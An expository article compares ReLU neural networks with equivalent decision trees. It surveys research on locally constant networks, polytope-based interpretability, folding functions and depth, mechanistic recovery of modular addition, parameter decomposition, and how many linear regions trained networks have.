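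They tested the method on five data sets about molecules. Four are classification tasks with 2,048 yes/no features, each recording the presence of a chemical substructure. The measure there is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The fifth, PDBbind, is a regression task. The other single trees came from three methods, one for single-feature trees and two for oblique ones, and the table gives the best of the three for each data set:

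| Data set | Locally constant network | Best other single tree | Random forest | Ensemble of smoothed locally constant networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bace (AUC) | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.869 | 0.874 |
| HIV (AUC) | 0.728 | 0.636 | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| SIDER (AUC) | 0.624 | 0.577 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Tox21 (AUC) | 0.781 | 0.676 | 0.839 | 0.822 |
| PDBbind (error, lower is better) | 1.508 | 1.530 | 1.256 | 1.219 |

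The locally constant networks were clearly better than the other single trees in classification, but only slightly better on PDBbind, where the gap of 0.022 is close to the variation between training runs. A random forest, which combines many ordinary trees, beat the single networks on all five datasets. On the HIV data, the other single-tree methods soon began to overfit as their trees got deeper, while the locally constant networks kept improving.

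Lee and Jaakkola attribute the networks' better results to their shared weights. An ordinary tree has no data from which to learn a test that no training example reaches, but in a locally constant network the test's weights follow from those of the neurons, which other examples have trained. This explanation is plausible, but the methods also differ in how they search for good tests, and the networks benefited from a technique that randomly drops weights during training, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of sharing. Still, trees that could choose every test separately did worse, which suggests that the relations between tests matter.

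### Jumps at a split, kinks in a network

A locally constant network can jump at a boundary because it computes its output from the pattern and discards the ReLU network's own output. An ordinary ReLU network can't jump, because when an input crosses the boundary of a single neuron, the linear rule changes by a multiple of that neuron's sum, which is zero on the boundary. In the two-neuron network, the rules x and 2x − 1 differ by x − 1, so they meet at x = 1.

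This restricts the leaves as well as the tests. Suppose we know the linear rule on one side of a boundary and the neuron that creates the boundary. With 54 features, an unrestricted linear rule on the other side would have 55 free coefficients, including the constant. In a ReLU network with one output, that rule must equal the known rule plus a multiple of the neuron's sum, so only the multiple is free. Most trees with linear leaves break this restriction somewhere and are not ReLU networks, so Aytekin's claim that neural networks are decision trees does not hold in reverse.

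A network can still imitate a jump with a steep ramp. The function (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ε)) / ε rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of ε. Its slope changes by 1/ε at the bottom and again at the top, 2/ε in total. This total is 20 for a ramp of width 0.1 and 2,000 for one of width 0.001, and it grows without limit as the ramp approaches a real jump. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) extends this reasoning to many features using Radon total variation, which measures how large the weights must be for a network with one hidden layer, however wide, to produce a given function. For a ramp like this one, it equals the total change of slope.

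Kumar proves that the measure is infinite for a single-feature tree that returns 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Networks with one hidden layer and a limit on their weights therefore can't approximate such a tree arbitrarily closely. They need more layers or ever larger weights. With two or more features, Kumar finds that the measure typically stays infinite even if each split's jump is replaced with a ramp. The argument relies on a result about piecewise-linear functions, although a product of two ramps is curved wherever both are rising. Blurring the whole tree makes the measure finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it then grows exponentially with the number of features. Much of the difficulty comes from the box's corners, because a neuron in a single hidden layer puts a kink along an entire line or plane through the input space, while the side of a box stops at a corner.

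The difficulty mostly disappears if only the yes/no decision matters. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite Radon total variation that equals 1 everywhere in the box and is below 1 everywhere else, so a cutoff at exactly 1 recovers the box. The cutoff is fragile because it is the highest value the score takes, and a network whose score is slightly too low inside the box would put those points outside. A network of finite width can in general only approximate the smooth score, so the exact recovery result applies to the idealised, infinitely wide network.

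Kumar's theorems concern networks with one hidden layer, but a ReLU network of any depth is continuous, so it cannot exactly equal a function with a jump. In Lee and Jaakkola's experiments, a network with the ordinary linear output, which has linear leaves and no jumps, did better than the locally constant network on three data sets and worse on Bace and PDBbind.

### Polytopes as units of meaning

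Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that the regions have a good deal to do with what a network has learned, which their existence alone does not show. The researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, and they asked which parts an explanation should be about.

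Many researchers prefer feature directions to single neurons, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. The outputs of a layer's neurons define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature direction is a direction in that space that stands for a recognisable property, such as fur. Black and colleagues see two problems with feature directions. First, a network may represent more features than it has neurons, in which case the directions overlap and the network relies on thresholds such as ReLU's to suppress the unwanted overlap. Second, the meaning of a direction can depend on scale. When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the network began to classify the picture as a cheetah, although the direction in that layer had stayed the same.

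Within one polytope the network is linear, so a direction keeps its meaning there. Black and colleagues divide the space of a hidden layer's activations into polytopes and identify each one by the activation pattern of the layers that follow, which they call a spline code. Two polytopes that share a boundary normally differ in the state of one neuron, so their linear rules are similar unless some weights are unusually large. The natural unit of meaning would then be a group of neighbouring polytopes. A tree is a poor guide to such groups because it can place neighbouring regions on distant branches. In the two-neuron tree, the root sends inputs just below and just above 0 into opposite halves, although their regions are neighbours. Counting the positions at which two spline codes differ avoids this problem, because the count doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

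Black and colleagues tested whether small areas of activation space have a single meaning by grouping activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 with a standard clustering program. Most of the clusters seemed to have one theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. They then clustered spline codes from GPT-2, which record only whether each neuron is on or off, and again found recognisable themes, including decimal points in numbers in one cluster and spans of time in another.

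These results support polytopes less than they may appear to. The researchers judged the themes by looking at examples, and nearby activations would tend to have similar meanings on almost any theory of how networks work. Black and colleagues make the latter point when they explain why small areas should have a single meaning. They also compared the clusters with 64 directions that they found in one layer of GPT-2 using a standard method, and most of these directions had a single meaning too. If a strong version of the polytope view were right, directions would change meaning as they cross from one polytope to another.

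Black and colleagues' second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure the density for a pair of images, they divided the number of positions where the spline codes differed by the distance between the activations. In trained InceptionV1, the density was higher for different classes, and the gap grew towards the output. An untrained network showed no such gap. They call the difference "small, but significant". The test had roughly 1,900 degrees of freedom, so even a slight difference could be highly significant, and most boundaries probably have little to do with the classes in question.

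A third prediction held only in part. If boundaries limit the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, a classifier should change its answer where an activation crosses many of them. Black and colleagues did find a dense shell of boundaries when they scaled activations down, roughly halfway to zero. When they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed in areas with few boundaries. They conclude that boundaries seem to mark only the inner limit of the range. (Language models of the GPT-2 type also rescale activations before each layer, which complicates any argument based on scale.)

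More recently, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) look at the boundaries around individual data points in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They follow a small neighbourhood of a point through the network and count the neurons that are on in one part of the neighbourhood and off in another. Late in training this count falls, which means that the points end up in large regions, far from boundaries. This happened in several image classifiers and in language models, including a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Around the same time, the networks' predictions became harder to alter with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input.

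Their explanation centres on a handful of activations that grow far larger than the rest. The distance from an activation vector x to a neuron's boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖,

so one very large entry in x moves the point away from the boundary of every neuron that gives this entry enough weight. When Fahradyan and colleagues set the six largest activations in Pythia 160M to zero, the count rose from 2,483 to 3,256. Doing the same to six random activations left it at 2,518. The comparison is lopsided, because a random activation is small and zeroing it barely disturbs the network, whereas removing the largest ones halved the model's accuracy. Still, these results suggest that training changes where the boundaries lie in a way that matters for behaviour. They leave open whether boundaries separate meanings, since the count doesn't distinguish a boundary between two classes from any other.

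### Clusters and reusable parts

An explanation in terms of parts should let us understand each part once and then recognise it in new combinations. Clusters of polytopes don't obviously allow this. Suppose photographs differ in 20 independent properties, such as whether they contain a duck and whether the day was sunny. With feature directions, we would need to describe only 20 directions, and the representation of a duck on a sunny day would be roughly the sum of two of them. If each cluster stands for one combination of properties, there could be about a million clusters (2²⁰), and understanding the one for sunny landscapes would not help us understand the one for sunny ducks.

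Black and colleagues largely accept this. They write that polytopes do not so far let us understand a network through features "that can be understood independently". They also point out that clustering allows only one feature to be present at a time, which is clearly too restrictive. But they deny that directions alone would solve the problem. When features overlap, each combination of them pushes different neurons over their thresholds, and it is often impossible to predict which ones without running the network. In that respect, each combination behaves like a feature of its own. They suggest looking for several features within one spline code instead of assigning the whole code to a cluster. They are not sure whether the benefits of their approach outweigh its drawbacks.

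The objection seems to deserve more weight than the reply gives it. Combinations behave differently, which is a reason to doubt that directions are sufficient, but this doesn't show what the missing parts are. The proposal to find them in spline codes included no experiment. In 2025 two of the authors, Braun and Sharkey, worked with others on a different approach, parameter decomposition, which aims to express a network's weights as a sum of simpler components, with only a few needed for any one input. The same component can be used in many regions, just as the weights of neuron C appear in every test for C.

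## The case that equivalence does not explain how a network works

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network has working parts and that an explanation should identify them. People who take this view can accept that a ReLU network has an equivalent tree and that its linear regions are real, but they object to calling the tree or the regions an explanation. They argue that explaining a network requires recovering the steps it performs.

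### What a complete table of answers leaves out

When a function has finitely many possible inputs, we can write it as a table with one row per input. For example, addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37, needs a table with 113 × 113 = 12,769 rows, one for each pair of numbers. This table gives the same answers as any network that adds correctly on this clock, whether the network stores each sum separately or uses a general method. The table does not explain how the network adds, because we could compile it without looking inside the network.

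Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every network that runs on one has finitely many possible inputs and is equivalent to a table that lists the output for each. The table is usually enormous. For images of 28 × 28 pixels that are either black or white, it would have 2^784 rows, a number with 237 digits. The table for clock addition would fit in a small file, but it explains no more than the large one, so size is not why a table fails to explain how a network works.

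So equal outputs aren't enough to show that the tree explains how the network works, and a defender of the tree has to find something else the two have in common. They could argue that we build the tree from the network's weights, that its tests are the conditions under which neurons switch on, and that its finitely many leaves cover infinitely many inputs. A small network that folds a line shows how much of the mechanism these features capture.

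### Folding an interval

Take the function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Between 0 and 1/2 it doubles x. Above 1/2 the second neuron switches on and the output comes back down along 2 − 2x, reaching 0 at x = 1. Picture a strip of paper that runs from 0 to 1. T folds it in the middle, so that its two ends meet at 0, and then stretches it back to its old length. If we apply T again to the result, we fold the strip a second time:

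| Input | After one fold | After two folds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 2x | 4x |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2x | 2 − 4x |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 2 − 2x | 4x − 2 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 2 − 2x | 4 − 4x |

For instance, an input of 0.3 becomes 0.6 after one fold and 0.8 after two. Each further fold doubles the number of linear pieces. Twenty folds take 40 neurons, two in each of 20 layers, and produce 2^20 = 1,048,576 pieces between 0 and 1. No two pieces have the same linear rule, so an equivalent tree needs at least that many leaves. The whole function can also be described by giving the formula for T and saying that it is applied twenty times.

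The tree is so large because each of its tests has to compare the original input, x, with a threshold. At every fold, the network compares the current value with 1/2. In the tree, the first comparison is x > 1/2. The second compares x with 1/4 on one branch and 3/4 on the other, and the third uses 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The twentieth level has 524,288 thresholds. The tree is still quick to use, since any input reaches its leaf after 20 tests. But the tree doesn't contain the values that each fold passes to the next, and those values make the short description possible.

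A careful reader might notice how regular the thresholds are and work out that the function is a repeated fold. That would explain the function, but it could still be wrong about the network. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same two folds as

4 ReLU(x) − 8 ReLU(x − 1/4) + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4).

Between 0 and 1, this gives the same output as T(T(x)). Since we can test the neurons of one layer in any order, it also has the same tree, with 1/2 at the root and 1/4 and 3/4 below. But its four neurons work side by side and nothing is folded. We can tell the two networks apart by removing a neuron. Each has exactly one neuron that switches on at x = 1/2. Without it, the output at x = 1 changes from 0 to −2 in the folding network and from 0 to −4 in the flat one. The tree they share can't predict both results. (For twenty folds, the flat design would need 1,048,576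 neurons instead of 40.)

The folding function comes from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015), where it is called the "mirror map" and has one more ReLU around it. The proof uses the fact that composing functions can produce more linear pieces than adding them. Adding two functions with k and l linear pieces gives at most k + l pieces, while feeding one into the other can give k × l. A network with few layers mostly adds, so it needs a huge number of neurons to produce as many pieces as a deep network.

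A year later, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to decision trees with multivariate splits and constant leaves, and to boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. In one case of the theorem, any sum of trees with up to about 134 million nodes in total differs from a particular 93-neuron ReLU network by at least 1/64 on average. Allowing the trees to be approximate therefore doesn't solve the problem of size.

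These functions are extreme, however. After twenty folds, moving x by about a millionth can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that depth has no advantage for them if we measure a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of neurons. By that measure, the network needed grows exponentially with the number of folds, however many layers we allow. If we scale T down to less than half its height, repeating it adds no new folds and only shrinks the output. The million leaves are therefore weak evidence about the networks people train. This caveat doesn't affect the comparison of the folding and flat networks, which needs only two folds.

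### Finding a tree and finding the algorithm

The equivalence also came up in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI safety. The post that started it, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that large language models are hard to read mainly because human text covers so much, and that any other kind of model with the same ability would be about as hard to read. One commenter saw a contradiction in the post. If we understand a group of neurons that detects curves in images, the commenter argued, we can replace it with ordinary code that does the same job. If we could do this for the whole network, we would have a readable program, and it makes sense to wish that people had written such programs directly.

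The reply used decision trees as a counterexample. It granted that one can turn a ReLU network into an exactly equivalent tree, though perhaps an enormous one. But converting an algorithm that a network has already learned doesn't mean that anyone could have discovered it as a tree. For many tasks, though not all, a search with tree-learning methods would last "until the continents collide and the sun cools".

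The folding function makes this believable. In the twenty-fold function, the average output is 1/2 on both sides of every threshold in the correct tree, so a program that grows trees greedily would score all the correct tests as useless. The program would also need at least one example for each of the million pieces. This comparison is a little unfair to trees, because Telgarsky chose the folding weights by hand, and the usual training methods for networks might not find them either. Trees also do well on some real tasks, as random forests did on Lee and Jaakkola's molecules.

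Another participant agreed that tree-learning programs are probably too crude for complex tasks but pointed out that people can write trees themselves. Before neural networks became standard in chess programs, programmers wrote functions for judging positions that were essentially decision trees, and these worked reasonably well.

The first commenter then raised a different objection, that an interpretation of a network must be the actual algorithm that training found and the weights carry out, not just a computation that behaves the same way. Training a network first and then converting it, as Aytekin does, avoids the difficulty of searching for a tree. But this second objection still applies, because the converted tree may not be that algorithm.

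### Clock addition as rotation

The commenter pointed to Neel Nanda, who with others had recovered an algorithm from a small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

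A table of the training pairs would fit the network equally well before and after this change, but internally the network had gone from memorising answers to using a general method. Nanda and colleagues found that the method had developed gradually while the memorised answers still dominated, and that the sudden improvement came when training removed those answers.

The method turns numbers into angles. For a whole number k, which sets the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the inputs a and b by the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb. It then combines them according to a formula from school trigonometry,

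cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and the corresponding formula for the sine. This adds the two angles, and because an angle starts again after a full turn, the sum wraps around at 113 automatically. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one, which scores 1. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies had equal weight, it would score about 1.4 in total, while the correct answer would score 5.

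Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it improved slightly. They also replaced the network's scores with the formula, using one fitted coefficient per frequency. The five coefficients explained 95% of the variance in over 1.4 million scores (113 possible answers for each of the 12,769 pairs). This replacement reduced the loss on test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results are much better evidence about the mechanism than matching outputs, because the account correctly predicted what would happen when parts of the network were removed.

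Other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Networks that add correctly all give the same answers, even if their mechanisms differ.

Recovering an algorithm also depends on describing the network in suitable terms. Networks that multiply on such a clock had seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they seemed to do so because researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write the numbers as powers of the same number. On a clock with 7 hours, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, because 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6 when divided by 7. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents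 and get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, just as 12 does. With a tool suited to multiplication, the network's frequencies separated cleanly and showed that it multiplies by adding exponents. But both successes concern small networks and tasks whose mathematics people already understood.

### Five properties in two dimensions

Nobody has a trigonometric formula for writing a sentence. To find the parts of larger networks, researchers often look for feature directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations of a layer as a sum,

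x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

in which each W is the direction for one feature and each x records how strongly that feature is present. A well-known example comes from networks that represent words as lists of numbers. If we subtract the list for "man" from that for "king" and add the one for "woman", we get approximately the list for "queen".

When a network represents more features than it has neurons, the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then restore them with a ReLU. When the features were often present, the network kept only the two most important. When they were rare, it stored all five in overlapping directions.

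Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the measurements along the five directions are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and approximately zero for the rest, which correctly identifies feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, their directions partly cancel. The measurement for each is 0.19, while the measurement for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only feature 2 remains, even though it is absent from the input. Superposition works as long as such combinations are rare.

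If a network uses superposition, a neuron can contribute to several unrelated features, and its on/off state may not correspond to any of them. A converted tree tests only these states, so a path through it can be correct about every neuron without showing any property that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy models, but they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

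### Taking the weights apart

Feature directions describe what a network represents, but they don't show how its weights turn one representation into the next. Parameter decomposition is meant to fill this gap. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies a new version of it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method split 24 of the model's weight matrices into subcomponents, each of which detects a single direction in its input and writes a single direction to its output. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and the method marked an average of 205 of them as needed at each position in a text.

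Splitting a network into components can also produce a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine making up one component for each training example that alone produces the right output for that example. Switching on only the matching component each time would give perfect outputs, even though the components have nothing to do with how the network works. To rule this out, they require the output to stay roughly the same whichever of the unneeded parts we remove or leave in. The made-up components would fail this test because they interfere with one another. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried random combinations of removals, and Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the combinations that damage the output most.

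They measured the error by the model's loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), where lower is better. The last column of the table shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss:

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
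| All with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 3.02 instead of 2.71 means the model typically assigns about 27% less probability to the correct next token. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million feature directions. They warn that such percentages are hard to compare across models.

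The search for damaging combinations gave worse results. Bushnaq and colleagues compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models predict exactly the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every combination, but they say theirs is less robust than they would like.

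One of their examples shows that a reduced model can predict the right output and still give a wrong account of how the full model works. After the text "< u , v", the full model gives a closing bracket, ">", a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues identified 158 subcomponents that together produce this prediction. When they removed the subcomponents that carry a particular attention layer's output from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from a reduced model made up of only the selected ones, it stayed at about 1. Anyone relying on the reduced model would have concluded that this layer didn't matter.

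Even the 158 subcomponents don't count as an explanation by Bushnaq and colleagues' standard. Their diagrams show which parts influence which others, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from a diagram alone.

### The argument for exactness

Defenders of the tree can reply that none of these accounts matches its network exactly. Five frequencies leave 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and the decomposed language model predicts like one whose training was stopped early. An average error also doesn't show which inputs an account gets wrong. If a network behaves dangerously on one rare kind of input, an account that is right on most inputs might miss it, while a full tree is right on every input. The tree's tests also correspond to real events inside the network, so it is more than a lookup table.

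This is a good reason to want exact descriptions, but it doesn't favour the tree over the network's own weights, which are also exact and usually far shorter. The tree adds an explicit list of regions and rules, which can help answer questions about outputs, such as whether a prediction can exceed some limit for a given range of inputs. It doesn't settle questions about mechanism, because the folding and flat networks share an exact tree but react differently when they lose a neuron. Nanda and colleagues' account is approximate, but it predicted what happened when they removed parts of the network.

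The decomposition is still a poor match for the language model. The model can't be written as an exact tree with linear leaves either, because its activation function, GELU, is smooth.

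## How many branches a trained network has

Removing contradictory paths cut Aytekin's tree for y = x² from 16 leaves to 5. A layer of 64 neurons gives 2^64 branches, about 18 quintillion, one for each possible activation pattern. Whether removing contradictory paths also helps there depends on how many of these patterns occur for at least one input. Each pattern that occurs defines a region of inputs, and the exact tree needs a leaf for each region. Only some of these regions contain data. Sattelberg and colleagues point out that a region can lie outside the range of realistic inputs, or inside it but be too small to contain a single example.

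### A single layer

With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, so the regions are the pieces into which these lines cut the plane. The first line makes two pieces. The second crosses the first and adds two more, the third crosses both and adds three, and the 64th adds 64. The total is 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081, as long as no two lines are parallel and no three meet in one point. For m neurons and n inputs, the number is

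C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

a classical result that Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, take as their starting point. For 64 neurons and two inputs it gives 1 + 64 + 2,016, which is 2,081 again. Nearly all of the 18 quintillion patterns are therefore contradictory.

Parallel lines and shared crossing points can only lower the number. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows a network with eight neurons and two inputs that has 16 regions, where the formula allows 37. Eight lines through a single point produce 16 regions. The paper uses its networks to prove that a controlled system settles at a resting point, and the boundaries naturally meet at that point. Random weights practically never produce parallel lines or shared crossing points, so an ordinary network with one hidden layer starts out with exactly as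 many regions as the formula gives. Training moves the regions but normally doesn't change their number.

Two inputs are an unusually favourable case, however. For the same 64 neurons, the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Regions with 64 neurons in one layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 43,745 |
| 10 | about 184 billion |
| 32 | about 10 quintillion |
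| 64 or more | 2^64, about 18 quintillion |

With at least as many inputs as neurons, we can normally find an input that gives every neuron whatever sum we like, because this only means solving 64 linear equations in 64 or more unknowns. Every pattern then occurs somewhere. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If a layer of 64 neurons reads such images, removing contradictory paths removes nothing. (Many of the patterns may require pixel values that no image can have, so the number within the range of real images could be smaller.)

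### How many regions depth can add

In a deeper network, the boundary of a later neuron bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. A straight line through the input space can therefore cross it several times, and the neuron can switch on and off repeatedly along the way. In 2014 Montúfar and colleagues proved how far this can go. For layers of m₁, …, m_L neurons and n inputs, Wang and Ročková (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, give their lower bound as

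⌊m₁/n⌋ⁿ × … × ⌊m_{L−1}/n⌋ⁿ × (C(m_L, 1) + … + C(m_L, n)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The last factor is the formula for a single layer without its first term, 1, and every earlier layer multiplies the result.

With two inputs, 96 neurons in a single layer produce 4,657 regions. The same neurons in three layers of 32 produce 34.6 million, because each of the first two layers contributes a factor of 16² = 256 and the last contributes 32 + 496 = 528. For one input and 20 layers of two neurons, the bound is 2^19 × 2 = 1,048,576, the same number of pieces that twenty folds of the interval produced.

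These numbers apply to weights chosen to give the most regions. A network of any size has only one region if its weights are all zero. Montúfar and colleagues' result therefore shows that some deep networks have an enormous number of branches, but not whether trained networks do.

### How many regions networks have before and after training

In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a version of the folding network, and most of its pieces disappeared. For a neuron to switch many times along a line, its sum has to cross zero many times. This requires either very steep slopes or weights and biases that fit each other closely, and random weights provide neither. They proved that, at the start of training, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the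 number of neurons times the segment's length. Each neuron adds about the same number of boundaries, whichever layer it is in.

Their second paper extends this to regions in the full input space. For a network with N neurons and n inputs, where N is at least n, the average number of regions in a cube is at most

volume of the cube × (T·N)ⁿ / n!

Depth doesn't appear in the formula, though it can affect the constant T. The theorem assumes that the weights and biases are random with continuous distributions, that no narrow range of bias values is too likely, and that no neuron's sum changes too steeply with the input. T depends on the limits in the last two assumptions. The cube must also exceed a minimum size, and the neurons must not share weights. Convolutional networks do share weights, so this rules them out. Hanin and Rolnick believe that a similar result holds for them but have not checked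 the details.

For wide networks with the usual random starting weights, the slopes stay within limits. Nothing guarantees this during training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions directly. They added the neurons one at a time and checked which existing regions each new boundary split. This method gives exact counts but is practical only for lines and planes. On lines through the origin and an MNIST image, they found roughly one region per neuron at the start. The number fell slightly early in training and then recovered. In planes through the origin and two images, the number began near N²/2 for N neurons, about the same as for a single layer, and again changed little over 20 passes through the data.

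They then tried to force the number of regions up by making a network with three layers of 32 neurons memorise random yes/no labels for random points in the plane. The theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for this network before training, compared with the 34.6 million that well-chosen weights could produce. The number rose as the network memorised more points, but only by a small factor, and training failed when there were too many points. Neither the learning rate nor the size of the starting weights made much difference.

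Randomly initialised networks already have few branches, and training keeps the number roughly the same, so training is not the reason trained networks have few. For a network with two or three inputs, the exact tree is large but manageable, even if the network is deep.

Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, counted regions in the full input space instead of in slices, for 1,100 small networks with random weights. They wrote out each network as a list of regions with their linear rules. The largest count was 1,852 regions, in a network with five hidden layers of ten neurons. Among networks with the same 50 neurons arranged in ten layers of five, the maximum was 228.

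Preto and Finger conclude that width adds more regions than depth, but their wider networks also had ten inputs instead of five, because the number of inputs always equalled the layer width. The single-layer formula alone predicts many more regions for these networks. Both maxima are also far below the 13.4 billion regions that 50 neurons in one layer with ten inputs would produce, partly because Preto and Finger only counted regions for inputs between 0 and 1. Their random weights were also positive on average, so many neurons in later layers probably stayed on for every input. Trained networks may behave differently. Preto and Finger expect trouble with networks of realistic size, because the number of regions rose steeply as the layers got wider.

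### Hundreds of inputs

The theorem is much less reassuring for images. With 96 neurons and 784 inputs, N is smaller than n, and the bound becomes 2^96, which is the number of all possible patterns, so it rules nothing out. With 10,000 neurons and T set to 1, N^784/784! has about 1,200 digits. This is tiny compared with 2^10,000, which has more than 3,000 digits, but nobody could store either tree. The results for lines and planes still hold, but they describe thin slices of the 784-dimensional input space.

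Counting the regions exactly is also hard in principle. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that the problem is NP-hard and #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no fast general method exists unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false. The formula for one layer doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't cover boundaries that are parallel or meet in unusual ways. With two or more hidden layers, even a good approximation is hard to compute.

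They also found that researchers use conflicting definitions of a linear region. Some count every activation pattern as a region, as a converted tree does, while others merge neighbouring regions that have the same linear rule. In the network with neurons A, B and C, seven of the eight patterns occur, so the first definition gives seven regions. Four of those patterns have C switched off and return 0, so the second definition merges them into one region and gives four in total. According to Hanin and Rolnick, the two counts are usually very similar, but published numbers are not always directly comparable.

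Better algorithms help when there are few inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues list the regions by stepping from each one to its neighbours, in parallel, and report that their program is more than 150 times faster than competing tools. They need the complete list because they have to check a stability condition in every region. Even with a better algorithm, the time needed to list the regions grows at least in proportion to their number.

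Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that a region has on average at most 2n neighbours, where n is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. In a network with 10,000 neurons and 54 inputs, a path through the tree can contain 10,000 tests, but the average region has at most 108 neighbours. The boundaries with those neighbours determine the region, and the remaining tests follow from them. Gaines and Bi also prove that we can get from any region to any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ boundaries, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of layers. For three layers of 32 neurons, the limit is 35,937 crossings, regardless of the number of inputs. In their experiments, regions that contained data had more neighbours on average than the others, so averages over all regions may not accurately describe the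 ones that matter in use.

### Nearly one region per image

Hanin and Rolnick report that a trained network with three layers of 64 neurons has on the order of 40,000 regions on the plane through three MNIST images. At most three of these regions contain the images. The network would use the other regions' rules for inputs that fall in them, but many of those inputs would look like odd mixtures of digits.

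Do two images ever share a region? Sattelberg and colleagues report that, even for simple networks trained on MNIST, fewer than 1% of the images do. They add that earlier work by Novak and colleagues found the same for other networks and data sets. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's measurements of the distance from an input to the nearest boundary, which on average lay roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. For 192 neurons, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. Changing a single pixel by 1 moves an image more than a hundred times as far. (The distances vary over many orders of magnitude, so some regions are much larger than others.)

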